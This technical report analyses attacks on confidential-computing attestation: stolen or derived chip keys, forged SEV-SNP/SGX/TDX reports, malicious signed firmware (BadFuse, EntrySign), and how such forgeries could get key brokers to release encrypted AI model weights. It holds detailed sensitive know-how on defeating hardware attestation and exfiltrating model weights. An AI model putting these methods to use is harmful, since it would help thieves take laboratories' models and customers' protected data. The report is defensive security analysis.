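Their result for SEV-SNP, which only the newest of the three processors supported, undermines the hospital's precaution of demanding newer firmware after a key has leaked. Buhren and Krachenfels found that for each firmware component the chip derives the secret for one version by hashing the secret for the version above it:

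s(v − 1) = SHA-384(s(v))

Someone who has the secret for version 10 can compute the one for version 9, but not the one for version 11. The researchers obtained the secret for version 255, the highest possible, so they could compute a valid device key for every combination of firmware versions on that chip. A thief with this secret can meet any minimum firmware version that a verifier sets. AMD acknowledged the findings to the researchers but declined to give an official statement.

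### TEE.fail and the replies from Intel and AMD

The SGAxe team used a processor flaw that Intel told them it would fix with an update, and the AMD study covered chips that AMD has since followed with newer generations. The interposer attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues described in *TEE.fail* in October 2025 worked on current servers. They recorded the traffic between a processor and its memory with second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated that such equipment would cost around $170,000.

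They used it to extract the provisioning certification key, Intel's equivalent of a device key, from a machine with the status UpToDate, which Intel gives to a fully trusted machine. With this key they certified their own attestation keys, then signed SGX and TDX quotes for enclaves that did not exist. Because the certificates were genuine and the machine was fully patched, even a customer who insisted on the latest updates would have accepted the quotes.

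The researchers tried this against live services. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, processes millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to keep its operators honest. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract the service's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. The forged quotes also defeated the protection of every application that relied on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX machines.

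Their test of NVIDIA's GPUs combined a counterfeit report with a relay. They presented attestation evidence from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. An application that hosts programming notebooks and another that gives access to a language model both accepted the evidence. Both ran without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

The GPU evidence was genuine, and the researchers had not stolen an NVIDIA key. Normally the verifier can rely on the measured code inside the processor's enclave to request evidence from the GPU that the code actually uses. When the processor's report is counterfeit, there may be no such code, and the operator can fetch the evidence from anywhere. A key from one Intel processor can therefore be enough to defeat a verifier's checks of both the Intel and NVIDIA reports.

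The AMD result was more limited. On fifth-generation EPYC processors, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from an encryption library running inside a protected virtual machine. Stealing those keys is serious for the customer whose application they belong to, but they are not the chip's device key, so the experiment did not produce a counterfeit SEV-SNP report.

AMD and Intel both continued to treat physical attacks as out of scope. Intel did so in an announcement also titled *TEE.fail* (2025). It had already acknowledged that two earlier interposer attacks could target SGX attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

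Ruling out physical attacks is reasonable only if the verifier also knows which chips are physically secure. Otherwise, an attacker can extract a key from a processor elsewhere and use it to impersonate a customer's server in a guarded building.

Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks are designed to let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation report. Some have since begun to check where the hardware is located.

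### From one chip's key to the root key

The three teams stole the secrets of individual chips, and none forged a chip certificate. Their results are still good evidence of what a stolen root key would allow, because the verifiers had no independent test for the presence of an enclave. Intel's server and the applications that used dstack accepted a signature that chained to a trusted root. A thief with the root key could produce such a signature by forging a chip certificate, and could emulate the enclave in the same way.

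The experiments show that a false machine can pass once its certificate chain has been accepted, but they do not show how many verifiers would accept a false chain from a forger. In every demonstration, the chipmaker itself had issued the certificates for the stolen keys. A thief with the root key would have to get false certificates accepted, and whether that is easy depends on each verifier's software.

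At the time of the SGX attack, Intel's attestation system used group signatures, which let any member of a group sign on the group's behalf. In the system's anonymous mode, a verifier could tell that some processor in the group had signed, but not which one. Each group contained millions of processors, so an attacker with one stolen key could forge reports that would pass as coming from any of them.

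Van Schaik and colleagues examined how forged reports would affect Town Crier, a service that uses SGX to feed outside data into blockchain contracts. Its designers wanted it to tolerate one compromised machine by comparing answers from several. In SGX's anonymous attestation mode, a single forger could supply every answer and so decide the result. Intel did not recommend this mode by default, and in the other mode a customer could see that the signatures all came from one machine.

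A stolen root key would make systems that identify each chip vulnerable again. The thief could give every counterfeit report a different chip identifier and certificate, which would satisfy a rule that requires reports from five separate machines. Blocking the chip named in a forged report would not stop the thief, because the next report could name a different chip.

The root key may be useful for more than certificates. In the generations that Buhren and Krachenfels examined, AMD used the same key to approve an early part of the Secure Processor's firmware.

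### What a counterfeit report cannot do

A counterfeit report does not decrypt the memory of an enclave that is already running, because the random key that protects the memory does not depend on the device key or the root key. A thief with AMD's root key who gained control of a server running genuine enclaves would still see encrypted data, unless they had another attack such as Fabricked.

The thief can't read earlier sessions either. When the hospital sent records to a genuine enclave last month, it encrypted them to a key whose private half existed only inside that enclave. The chip's signature certified only the public half, so forging a new signature does not reveal the private one. However, a thief who has a chip's device key could probably compute the storage keys that the chip derives from it. The issuing or root key would not help with this, because a fake chip created with either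 one would not have the real chip's secrets.

The forger obtains nothing new unless someone connects to the emulated enclave and trusts it. In the hospital example, the hospital already connects to the cloud company's servers. A foreign intelligence service with the same key would have to divert the hospital's traffic, break into the cloud company, or offer a service that the hospital chose to use. Stealing the root key is therefore most useful to someone who already operates the machines or can take the operator's place.

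A forger can sometimes deceive an existing enclave. Signal had designed a service in which a group of enclaves limited how often anyone could guess a user's password, and the enclaves admitted each other based on attestation. Van Schaik and colleagues argued that a forger who took over one member could become the group's leader, the only member that users communicate with, and then read or alter the secrets the service held for users.

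Secret Network, a blockchain designed to keep contracts confidential, stores the same master key in the enclave of every participating computer. Chuang and colleagues note that they could have used their stolen Intel key to pass off a fake participant as genuine. Instead, they read a key from a real enclave's memory traffic and used it to obtain the master key. In systems like these, a single counterfeit report could expose data that genuine enclaves had protected for years.

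Moving a virtual machine creates a similar opening. SEV-SNP lets a cloud company transfer a running machine to another server with the help of a migration agent, a second protected machine that receives the first one's internal state, including a key for the memory pages in transit. Buhren and Krachenfels describe how a forger could use a false report to persuade the owner to accept a malicious agent, which could then decrypt the machine's memory. The attack requires the owner to accept the false report and the forger to have access to the cloud company's controls for moving machines.

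A forger can also do harm without receiving secrets if people rely on the supposed enclave's results. A false Town Crier machine could report an invented share price to a contract that pays out based on that price. To steal secrets, the forger needs a person or system that will send them, and a key broker does so automatically for any machine whose report satisfies its policy.

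## Malicious firmware with a genuine signature

A thief with AMD's firmware signing key could load their own firmware onto a real AMD chip, then have the chip start a real protected virtual machine and sign a report about it. They would not need to imitate an enclave. The hospital would be dealing with genuine hardware and certificates, but the firmware in control would be the thief's. Whether the hospital could notice depends on how the chip checks its firmware and how much information about the firmware the report includes.

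### How the chip decides what to run

The Secure Processor starts before the rest of an AMD server chip. It first runs boot code stored in read-only memory in the silicon, which nobody can change after manufacture. AMD keeps the rest of the firmware in a flash memory chip on the motherboard so that it can be corrected. The server's operator can also rewrite the flash chip, so the boot code has to check what it loads from there.

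Buhren and Krachenfels traced this check on three generations of server processor. Shen and Qin (2026) traced it again on the third, Milan, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. The check has four steps.

1. The boot code reads AMD's public key from the flash chip.
2. It hashes the key with SHA-384 and compares the result with a digest that AMD stored in the read-only memory. If the two differ, it refuses the key.
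3. It uses the key to check the signature on the next program, the bootloader, and runs the bootloader if the signature is valid.
4. The bootloader checks and loads later programs, including the SEV firmware, which sets up protected virtual machines and signs their reports.

Under secure boot, an operator who puts a different public key on the flash chip fails the key check, and one who alters the bootloader fails the signature check. Someone with AMD's private key can sign an altered bootloader that passes both.

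In the first two generations, the root key that heads AMD's certificate chain also approves both the bootloader and the SEV firmware. On Milan, the root key still approves the bootloader, but the bootloader contains a separate public key for checking the SEV firmware, so AMD has at least two firmware signing keys for Milan. The root key is more powerful than the SEV firmware key because the bootloader decides what else may run. Using the root key for both certificates and firmware also makes it harder to keep offline, since AMD needs it for every new bootloader and would need it only very rarely for certificates.

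Each signed program's header contains its security version number. The signature covers the header, so an operator can't relabel an old release as a new one. But the signer chooses the number, and the chip can't check whether it is right for the code.

### What the hospital can learn about the firmware

A verifier could identify firmware by its signer, its version number or its contents. The signer is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that AMD approved whatever is running. A version number also shows the security level AMD assigned to that version. A hash of the contents identifies the exact bytes, as the measurement does for the virtual machine.

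A thief with the signing key would pass a test of the signer or of the version. A content hash would expose them, provided that code outside their control calculates it and the verifier compares it with a list they can't alter. The chipmakers differ in which of these they offer:

| Firmware | What a distant verifier can check | Would malicious firmware signed with the stolen key stand out? |
|---|---|---|
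| AMD's bootloader, SEV firmware and microcode | Version numbers | No, because the thief can copy the current numbers |
| Intel's microcode | Version numbers | No, for the same reason |
| Intel's TDX module | Version numbers and a hash | Yes, if the verifier checks the hash and the code that calculated it is honest |
| NVIDIA's GPU firmware | Measurements, compared with NVIDIA's published values | Yes, on the same two conditions |

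Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor's main cores that controls how some of the ordinary machine instructions behave.

AMD published part of the Secure Processor's source code in 2023. A customer could inspect that code, but the attestation report contains no firmware hash, so they could not confirm that a particular server runs it.

Asad and colleagues describe two fields that AMD has since added in the latest format of its reports. They record which security fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now, so a verifier can distinguish a machine that has enabled a fix from one that merely runs newer firmware. When AMD fixed the Secure Processor flaw on Milan in December 2025, it left the bootloader's version number unchanged and used a single flag to indicate the fix.

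These fields help against an operator who has neglected updates, but not against malicious firmware, which can write any value into them. A flag is also weaker than a version number, because the chip's device key depends on the version numbers and not on the flags. If an attacker had taken the device key from an unrepaired Milan chip, and the repair left those version numbers unchanged, the attacker could still sign reports with the flag set.

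### The code that nothing can measure

AMD could have the chip hash its bootloader and everything loaded afterwards, and include the hashes in the report. This would not work for the boot code, because nothing runs before it that could hash it. If the boot code hashed itself, a malicious version could report the hash of the legitimate one.

Every design therefore starts with some code that customers have to trust without a measurement. Chipmakers keep this code small and fix it in the silicon so that nobody can replace it. The hospital's only evidence that the boot code is sound is AMD's certificate for the chip, which amounts to AMD's word that it made the chip properly.

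Flaws in the boot code are also permanent, because the code is built into the silicon. Milan's boot code has a flaw in how it handles encrypted firmware, which AMD disclosed in 2021 without technical details. Shen and Qin found that an operator can still exploit it by installing an old bootloader, because Milan chips accept old releases that carry AMD's signature. To address the flaw, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number so that customers could reject machines running the old version.

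That remedy works only if an attacker who has taken over old firmware can't sign reports as though the chip were running new firmware. AMD's versioned device keys are meant to prevent such forgeries.

### How the version number changes the key

Every AMD chip has a secret stored in fuses, tiny switches that can be set only once. The boot code turns this secret into s(255), the top of the hash chain that Buhren and Krachenfels uncovered. To get s(v) for a bootloader labelled v, it applies SHA-384 to s(255) 255 − v times.

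The boot code then passes two values to the bootloader. One is a further hash of s(v), which leads to the device key for version v. The other is s(v − 1), which leads to the keys for older versions and lets a chip sign at a lower level than the one it is running. The boot code also blocks access to the original secret until the next restart. A bootloader's label therefore determines which keys the firmware can compute:

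| Label on the bootloader | Hashes applied to the chip's secret | Bootloader versions whose keys the firmware can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 252 | 0 to 3 |
| 4 | 251 | 0 to 4 |
| 127 | 128 | 0 to 127 |
| 255 | 0 | All of them |

If an attacker exploits a flaw in a genuine bootloader labelled version 3, the hospital can protect itself by requiring version 4, because the attacker would have to reverse SHA-384 to get the version 4 key.

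A thief with the signing key can label their own bootloader as version 255, so the boot code doesn't hash the secret down before passing on its two values. The thief's code receives s(254) and a hash of s(255), but not s(255) itself. Those two values are enough to compute the key for every version, so Shen and Qin treat them as equivalent to the chip's secret.

The same process repeats for the rest of the firmware. AMD's full version has eight numbers, of which four are in use on Milan and four are reserved. After the boot code has processed the bootloader's number, one extra hash ends that stage, and the count for the next number starts again from 255.

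Suppose a Milan chip has bootloader version 4, SEV firmware version 24 and microcode version 219, and the other five version numbers are zero. The bootloader's stage takes 252 hashes, including one to close it. The five zeros take 256 each, the SEV firmware takes 232 and the microcode takes 37, for a total of 1,801. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, so a thief who has the chip's secret can change the version they claim almost as easily as they can edit the report.

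The thief would need the label 255 only once, to obtain the secret, and would then put whatever version the hospital expects in forged reports. Using 255 there would be a poor choice because AMD's certificate service accepts values only up to 127 for three of the version numbers on Milan, and a version far above the current release would look odd.

Because each stage builds on the one before, a verifier has to set a minimum for every number. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that someone who controls an old bootloader can start the later stages from 255 and produce a valid key for that bootloader with the newest possible SEV firmware. They don't count this as a vulnerability, because the old bootloader is insecure and has more privileges than the SEV firmware. Even so, a hospital that checked only the SEV firmware's number would accept the key.

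The order also limits a thief who has only Milan's separate key for SEV firmware. That thief can't change the bootloader's version number, but they can label their SEV firmware version 255 and compute keys for every SEV firmware and microcode version under the bootloader the chip is really running. If that bootloader is up to date, those keys would satisfy any hospital.

### BadFuse: a chip that accepted the researchers' key

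Shen and Qin's BadFuse (May 2026) is the closest experiment to the theft of a firmware signing key, because they made a chip accept their own key.

The researchers worked on Milan-generation EPYC 7413 processors. They assumed the attacker was a dishonest cloud operator who controlled all of the server's ordinary software, could rewrite its flash chip, and never needed to open the machine. They used the old flaw in the boot code to take control of the Secure Processor, an attack they named MilanLaunchy. AMD's version scheme still worked at that point, because they were running the oldest bootloader and could not compute the keys for any updated one.

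The researchers got past this limit with BadFuse. AMD had left firmware able to change a setting that determines which signing key the boot code trusts. The researchers substituted their own key, signed firmware labelled 255, and obtained the chip's secret. They also recovered the secret without replacing the key. With the secret, they could forge valid reports from that chip for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

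The experiment confirms that whoever decides which firmware a chip accepts can obtain the secret behind all its device keys, as expected from the key derivation. The researchers had to exploit two flaws on each chip before it would accept their firmware, whereas an attacker who stole AMD's signing key could run firmware on any Milan chip without exploiting a flaw.

Shen and Qin tested only Milan. The published attack, MilanLaunchy, would not work on chips with the newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 core designs, because an extra check blocks it. That check relies on AMD's signature, so it would not stop someone who had stolen the signing key. AMD still uses versioned keys on newer chips, so the same reasoning probably applies to them.

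The researchers reported BadFuse to AMD on April 8, 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on MilanLaunchy, which exploited a vulnerability that was already public. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a brief published on May 12, does not mention BadFuse and describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware.

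AMD is right that current firmware blocks the first step, but the attacker can reinstall the old release. The 2021 mitigation relied on customers seeing the old version number in the report. BadFuse lets the attacker sign a report with a new version number, which defeats the protection that AMD's reply relies on. A hospital that accepts any Milan chip with up-to-date version numbers would accept a forged report from a chip whose secret an attacker had extracted this way.

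### Deriving keys from the firmware's contents

Both research teams suggest basing the device key on what the firmware contains. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, has published a scheme for doing this called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). The boot code hashes the next program and combines the digest with the chip's secret:

next secret = H(current secret, digest of the next program)

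It then blocks access to the original secret and passes on only the new one. The next program can do the same for the program after it. The resulting key depends on every program in the sequence, so changing one byte in any of them gives a different key.

Under this scheme, a chip would still run the thief's malicious bootloader, because the signature is valid. But the chip would give the bootloader a secret that matches its own digest, and the key derived from that secret would not match any that AMD had certified. Buhren and Krachenfels write that secrets extracted this way would be useless to an attacker, because they would depend on the attacker's own code. To get a certificate for the new key, the thief would also need the issuing key or some way to get a certificate from AMD. This protection would fail if AMD's certificate service certified any firmware with a valid signature, so the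 service would have to keep its own list of approved digests.

DICE can't protect a chip whose original secret has leaked. BadFuse's second method recovered that secret directly, and Shen and Qin propose a DICE-like design only against the first method. DICE also gives limited help when AMD's own firmware has a flaw. An attacker who exploits a genuine release gets the key for that release's true digest. AMD has certified that key, so verifiers would have to stop accepting the release.

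The scheme would make AMD's updates harder. Every firmware change, including those unrelated to security, would produce a new key and require a new certificate. Chips could no longer sign as an older version, which SEV-SNP relies on between a firmware update and the arrival of new certificates. Shen and Qin add that AMD would be unable to issue several releases under one version number.

They also suggest a smaller change, which is to derive device keys partly from the public key used to verify the firmware. A chip that trusted the researchers' substitute key would then derive different device keys, so BadFuse's first method would fail. The change would not help if AMD's key were stolen, because the same public key would verify both the thief's firmware and AMD's.

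### Microcode that AMD never signed

In a second case, researchers got AMD chips to run unapproved code without having AMD's signing key. AMD chips accept microcode patches only if they carry a valid signature, and a Google team found a flaw in that check, which they called EntrySign. According to Google's explanation, quoted in a post on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2025), the check used CMAC as a hash function. CMAC is designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key, and it is not a safe hash function against someone who knows that key. In the talk *EntrySign*, a member of the Google team reports that they obtained the necessary key information and could run arbitrary microcode on every AMD processor design from Zen to Zen 5 (spq, 2025).

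The attacker needs administrator rights on the server, outside any virtual machine, and a cloud company always has those rights. Google warned in its advisory, as quoted in inks' *AMD* (2025), that an attacker could use the flaw (CVE-2024-56161) to compromise virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. In its bulletin *AMD SEV Confidential Computing Vulnerability*, first published in February 2025, AMD agreed that a protected virtual machine could lose its confidentiality and integrity. AMD rated the severity as high and added Zen 5 to the affected products in April.

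Ubuntu's *CVE 2024 56161* describes a repair in two parts. An update to the server's start-up firmware corrects the signature check, and an update to the SEV firmware lets attestation reports reflect the correction. A dishonest operator could skip the first update, so the hospital depends on the report to show that it was installed. AMD's minimum SEV firmware version is 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa. For the two generations before Milan, which lack SEV-SNP, AMD lists corrected microcode but no version that a customer could look for in a report.

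EntrySign let anyone who understood the flaw do roughly what a thief could do with AMD's microcode signing key. AMD could fix it by correcting the faulty signature check, which now rejects forged patches. But a patch signed with a stolen key would pass the corrected check. AMD would have to make its chips stop accepting the key, which is difficult when acceptance of that key is built into the silicon.

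Neither Google's summary nor AMD's bulletin claims that malicious microcode exposes a chip's device key, which AMD keeps in the Secure Processor, away from the main cores. The separation may be weaker at Intel. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, a researcher named Ermolov used arbitrary microcode in March 2026 to extract SGX's global wrapping key from Gemini Lake, a line of low-power Intel processors. This is weak evidence, since it is a one-line entry in a secondary source. If it is accurate, the exposed key would be the one CENSUS described as protecting the fused secrets of all processors with the same microarchitecture.

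### Intel's enclave signing key

For attestation, Intel's closest equivalent to AMD's bootloader key may be the key that signs Intel's own SGX programs. The processor reserves the provisioning certification key for one of these programs, which it identifies by its signer.

A thief with Intel's signing key could sign a program that requests the provisioning certification key on a genuine processor and sends the key to the thief. This is an inference from how the processor derives the key, not a demonstrated attack.

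The thief would gain less from each chip than someone who stole AMD's bootloader key. Intel's key derivation also includes the processor's firmware level, which the signer of an SGX program doesn't set. The thief therefore couldn't choose a label that unlocks every version, but would get the key for the level the processor is running. That key would often be enough, as the forged quotes in the TEE.fail experiments showed.

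### Reading a virtual machine on a genuine chip

Buhren and Krachenfels tricked the boot code on AMD's second-generation server processors into accepting their own key. They then loaded a copy of the latest SEV firmware, altered so that it did not enforce the customer's rule against debugging. This let them decrypt the virtual machine's memory with AMD's own debugging command.

The customer's attestation check would still have succeeded. The measurement covers the virtual machine's starting code but not the chip's firmware, so altering the firmware did not change the measurement. In the hospital's case, the expected program would be running on a genuine chip with genuine memory encryption, but the cloud company could still read the patient records.

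Because the Secure Processor manages the memory keys, malicious firmware gives an attacker access to a running enclave that a counterfeit report does not. But the attacker must control the particular server that hosts the victim. The cloud company already controls it, while an outsider would first have to break in. That would not necessarily require physical access, since Shen and Qin rewrote the flash chip through the server's remote management controller.

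The attack might even work after a customer's virtual machine has passed attestation. Shen and Qin note that an operator can load new SEV firmware without restarting the server, so a thief could presumably replace the firmware underneath a virtual machine while it runs. If the new firmware had the same version number as the old, later attestation reports would show no change. Neither team tested this.

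Cloud companies that use AMD's loaded keys face an additional risk, because malicious firmware on one machine could copy the signing key that the machine shares with many others.

A thief who wants to forge reports could buy a Milan processor, run their firmware on it once and keep the chip's secret. They could then forge that chip's reports on any computer, and AMD's service would supply the certificates. But each chip provides only one identifier, so imitating a hundred servers would require running the firmware on a hundred chips.

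## Model weights released only to attested machines

Imitating one server may be enough to steal an AI model, if that server is entitled to receive it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a readable copy and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), customers are asking AI laboratories for increasingly valuable models to run on infrastructure they control, including national clouds that keep data inside one country.

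Confidential computing lets a laboratory supply model weights to a customer without giving the customer a readable copy. The laboratory sends the weights encrypted, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to machines whose attestation reports pass its policy. Here the hospital from the earlier examples may own the server, and the laboratory needs assurance that the hospital can't read the weights on it.

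### From encrypted file to running model

The steps below combine two published designs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* is by NVIDIA.

1. The laboratory builds the program that will load and run the model, and computes its measurement. The program contains no secrets, because the customer can take its files apart.
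2. The laboratory encrypts the weights, gives the decryption key to the broker and writes a policy that lists the acceptable measurements, firmware and chip settings.
3. The customer stores the encrypted weights on its own disks and starts the program in a protected virtual machine with GPUs attached.
4. The broker's verifier sends a nonce. The program makes a fresh key pair and collects reports from the processor and the GPUs, all tied to the nonce. The processor's report also covers the new public key.
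5. The verifier checks the signatures, certificates and revocation lists, and compares the reports with the policy.
6. The broker encrypts the weights' key to the program's public key and sends it.
7. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory, passes them to the GPUs and begins to answer requests.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the broker, including the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model and the laboratory's own machine. The key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the laboratory's administrator account can edit its policy and decrypt the weights without an attestation report. If the laboratory runs the broker on its own machine, it has to write software that checks reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult.

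The third place to keep the key is inside the enclave that runs the model. The key never leaves that enclave, so an attacker can't use a forged report to get it released. But someone still has to deliver the weights to the enclave, and the sender has only an attestation report to show that the enclave is real, so a forger would attack the delivery instead.

In NVIDIA's flow for customers' premises, the laboratory loads its keys and policy into a key service at the customer's site. The laboratory would probably see less about who requests keys than if it ran the service on its own machine.

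### What is running in late 2026

Google already sells models this way. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's software on customers' premises, and that they use confidential computing on both processors and GPUs. Google Cloud documents a version that runs Gemini 2.5 Flash on one certified Dell server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The customer gives Google the server's hardware identifiers, a Google technician installs the software, and the machine attests through Intel's service. If the server loses its connection to Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes, its virtual machines shut down until the connection returns. Google Cloud explains the attestation but not how the weights' key reaches the machine. Dell says the models stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory.

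Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers Gemini through the same Google product on fully air-gapped servers, which have no outside network connection. These servers can't send Google a heartbeat, so whatever releases the key has to be on the customer's side.

*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the two companies began to offer Claude models inside customers' own data centres in December 2026. AWS operates the machines and promises "zero operator access" to the data on them, a promise that relies on its own Nitro system. In AWS's Nitro Enclaves, the hypervisor supplies the attestation document. If a broker guards the Claude weights in a similar way, a thief would need Amazon's key and would gain little from AMD's or Intel's.

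Manifold Labs goes further and releases keys to hosts it doesn't know. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which anonymous owners rent out Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Each owner downloads an encrypted virtual machine, and a broker releases the disk's key after Intel's verification service approves the machine's report.

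Other designs are at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted loader that decrypts weights and passes them to the GPUs, and calls the work early research. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released its Weight Custody Manifest as a developer preview in September 2026. The company reports running the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is weaker evidence, because Help Net Security found that all 91 checks use invented certificates and skip cryptographic verification of GPUs.

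### Why the weights are supposed to be safe

The laboratory wants to conclude that nobody can read the weights outside a program it has approved. That conclusion requires nine premises, five of which depend on a chipmaker's signature.

| Premise | What supports it | Does it rest on a chipmaker's signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can decrypt the weights without the key | The strength of the cipher | No |
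| The broker gives the key only to machines that satisfy the policy | The broker's software and administrators | No |
| The processor's report comes from a genuine chip | The chip's certificate | Yes, Intel's or AMD's |
| The processor's firmware measures and isolates programs correctly | The firmware's signature and version numbers | Yes, Intel's or AMD's |
| The approved program is running, and only it can open the broker's reply | The measurement and public key in the report | Yes, Intel's or AMD's |
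| The GPUs are genuine and in their confidential mode | The GPUs' reports | Yes, NVIDIA's |
| Those GPUs are the ones the approved program is using | The approved program, which sets up the encrypted link | Yes, Intel's or AMD's, indirectly |
| The approved program does not leak the weights | Source code audits and reproducible builds | No |
| Nobody beside the machine can read its memory or keys | Guards, locks and the chip's physical design | No |

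A broker's policy may list these checks separately, but a thief who can sign a processor's report can defeat four of them at once, because the thief writes the fields that the broker checks. The audit of the approved program is still sound, but the broker sends the key to a different program.

An attacker can also obtain the key that decrypts the weights without a stolen chipmaker key. If the laboratory retires a flawed program but forgets to remove its measurement from the policy, the attacker can run the old program on a genuine chip and exploit the flaw to extract the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

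The measurement may also cover too little. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which one protected virtual machine runs many customers' programs. The programs share one launch measurement, so a broker that checked only that measurement would release one program's key to any of the others. Confidential AI had to add a separate identity for each program.

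*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage their servers. An administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read what is there. It proposes releasing keys only to a measured application, because the administrator could use a key released to the whole machine.

### Evidence from two chipmakers

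A thief would apparently need to steal signing keys from two companies to fool a broker that requires reports from both the processor and the GPU. Schambach and colleagues check the two reports separately, the processor's with Intel's certificates and the GPU's with NVIDIA's, and release the decryption key only after both pass.

A thief who can forge only the processor's report can start the loading program in an ordinary virtual machine and combine the forged report with a genuine GPU report, relayed from another computer if necessary, as in the TEE.fail experiments. The broker then releases the key to the unprotected virtual machine, where the thief copies the weights before they reach any GPU.

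Patidar and colleagues place the GPU's report inside the data that the Intel processor signs, so that nobody can combine reports from different machines. A thief who controls the Intel signature can still put any GPU report there. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) write in *C8s* that an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode must be paired with a processor that supports confidential computing, and that the processor is the trust anchor for both.

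A thief with only an NVIDIA key can't read the weights in the processor's memory, because the approved program runs in a genuine enclave. But according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the weights are also readable in the GPU's protected memory. If the thief could imitate a GPU in software and authenticate it with the stolen key, the approved program would set up an encrypted link and send it the weights. This is an inference, not a demonstrated attack, and imitating a GPU well enough to satisfy its driver would be much harder than signing a false report.

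Theft of either company's key could expose the weights, because both devices handle them in readable form. The GPU check is still useful against a customer without a stolen key, who might otherwise attach an ordinary GPU to a genuine enclave and read the weights from the GPU's memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the broker would release the key directly to the GPU, and the processor would only pass along encrypted data. A forged Intel or AMD report would then not help an attacker, provided that the GPU refused to run any program that copied the weights out. NVIDIA's key would be the only chipmaker's key the design relied on.

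### Four thieves with the same key

Suppose that the broker accepts any genuine chip of a certain processor model, and that four thieves each have the device key of one such chip. The thieves differ in what else they can access.

| Thief | Encrypted weights | Route to the broker | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who hosts the machine | On the customer's own disks | Part of the service | A GPU report, which the customer's own GPUs can supply |
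| Insider at a cloud company | In storage that the company runs | Through the host computer | Permission to read that storage and act on that host, and a GPU report |
| Outsider | None | None | A copy of the encrypted weights, a route to the broker and a GPU report |
| State that can reach both | Stolen, or obtained from a customer or cloud company | Through the same people | A broker that will still release the key, and a GPU report |

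The customer needs the least, because the laboratory has already delivered the encrypted weights and told the broker to expect requests from the customer's site. A forged request would look to the broker like the server restarting. The customer may not even need a key stolen from a chipmaker. TEE.fail describes extracting a processor's key by recording traffic to DDR5 memory, which Google's certified server also uses, and the customer can work on that server in private. A key taken from it would also belong to a chip that the laboratory expects to see.

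What a cloud insider needs depends on who runs the broker. If the cloud company runs it, an insider with enough control over the key service can decrypt the weights directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the provider has both physical and network access to such a service. If the laboratory runs its own broker, the insider needs a forged report. The cloud company operates the host programs that carry the enclave's traffic to storage and to the broker, so an insider who controls them already has the encrypted weights and a way to request the key. An insider without access to that host or the storage is in nearly the same position as an outsider.

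An outsider who has only a forged report has no weights to decrypt. Recordings of the broker's earlier replies don't help, just as recordings of the hospital's earlier sessions don't. Breaking into a customer may be the outsider's easiest route, since the customer has both missing pieces. On a network like Manifold's, the outsider can register as a provider. Patidar and colleagues tie each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first attested, which makes it harder to move the machine elsewhere. A forger who makes every request from one address would satisfy that rule.

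A state may be able to recruit the insider, break into the customer or become a customer itself. It can also copy the encrypted weights years before it can decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of this "harvest now, decrypt later" approach and say it could succeed if, for example, the key service is later compromised. A forged report could also obtain the key, but only while the broker still holds it and the policy still accepts that kind of chip. If the laboratory has destroyed every copy of the key, even a state with a perfect forgery has to break the cipher.

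### Thirty-two bytes and a terabyte

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. A trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long, about 31 billion times smaller than the one-terabyte model it decrypts.

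This difference matters because some defences work by making a large theft slow. Anthropic suggests also limiting outgoing traffic from servers that hold readable weights. If a laboratory capped such a server at 10 megabytes a second, copying out a terabyte would take about 28 hours, which might give someone time to notice. At the same speed, the broker's reply would leave in less than a millisecond, even if certificates and headers made it 4 kilobytes long. Encrypting the model in a thousand parts, each with its own key, would add only 32 kilobytes to the reply.

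The laboratory has already delivered the terabyte of encrypted weights to the customer, and decrypting it is quick. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives a top speed of about 13.9 gigabytes a second for one processor core using AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher. At that speed, one core would decrypt a terabyte in about 72 seconds if the disks could supply the data that fast.

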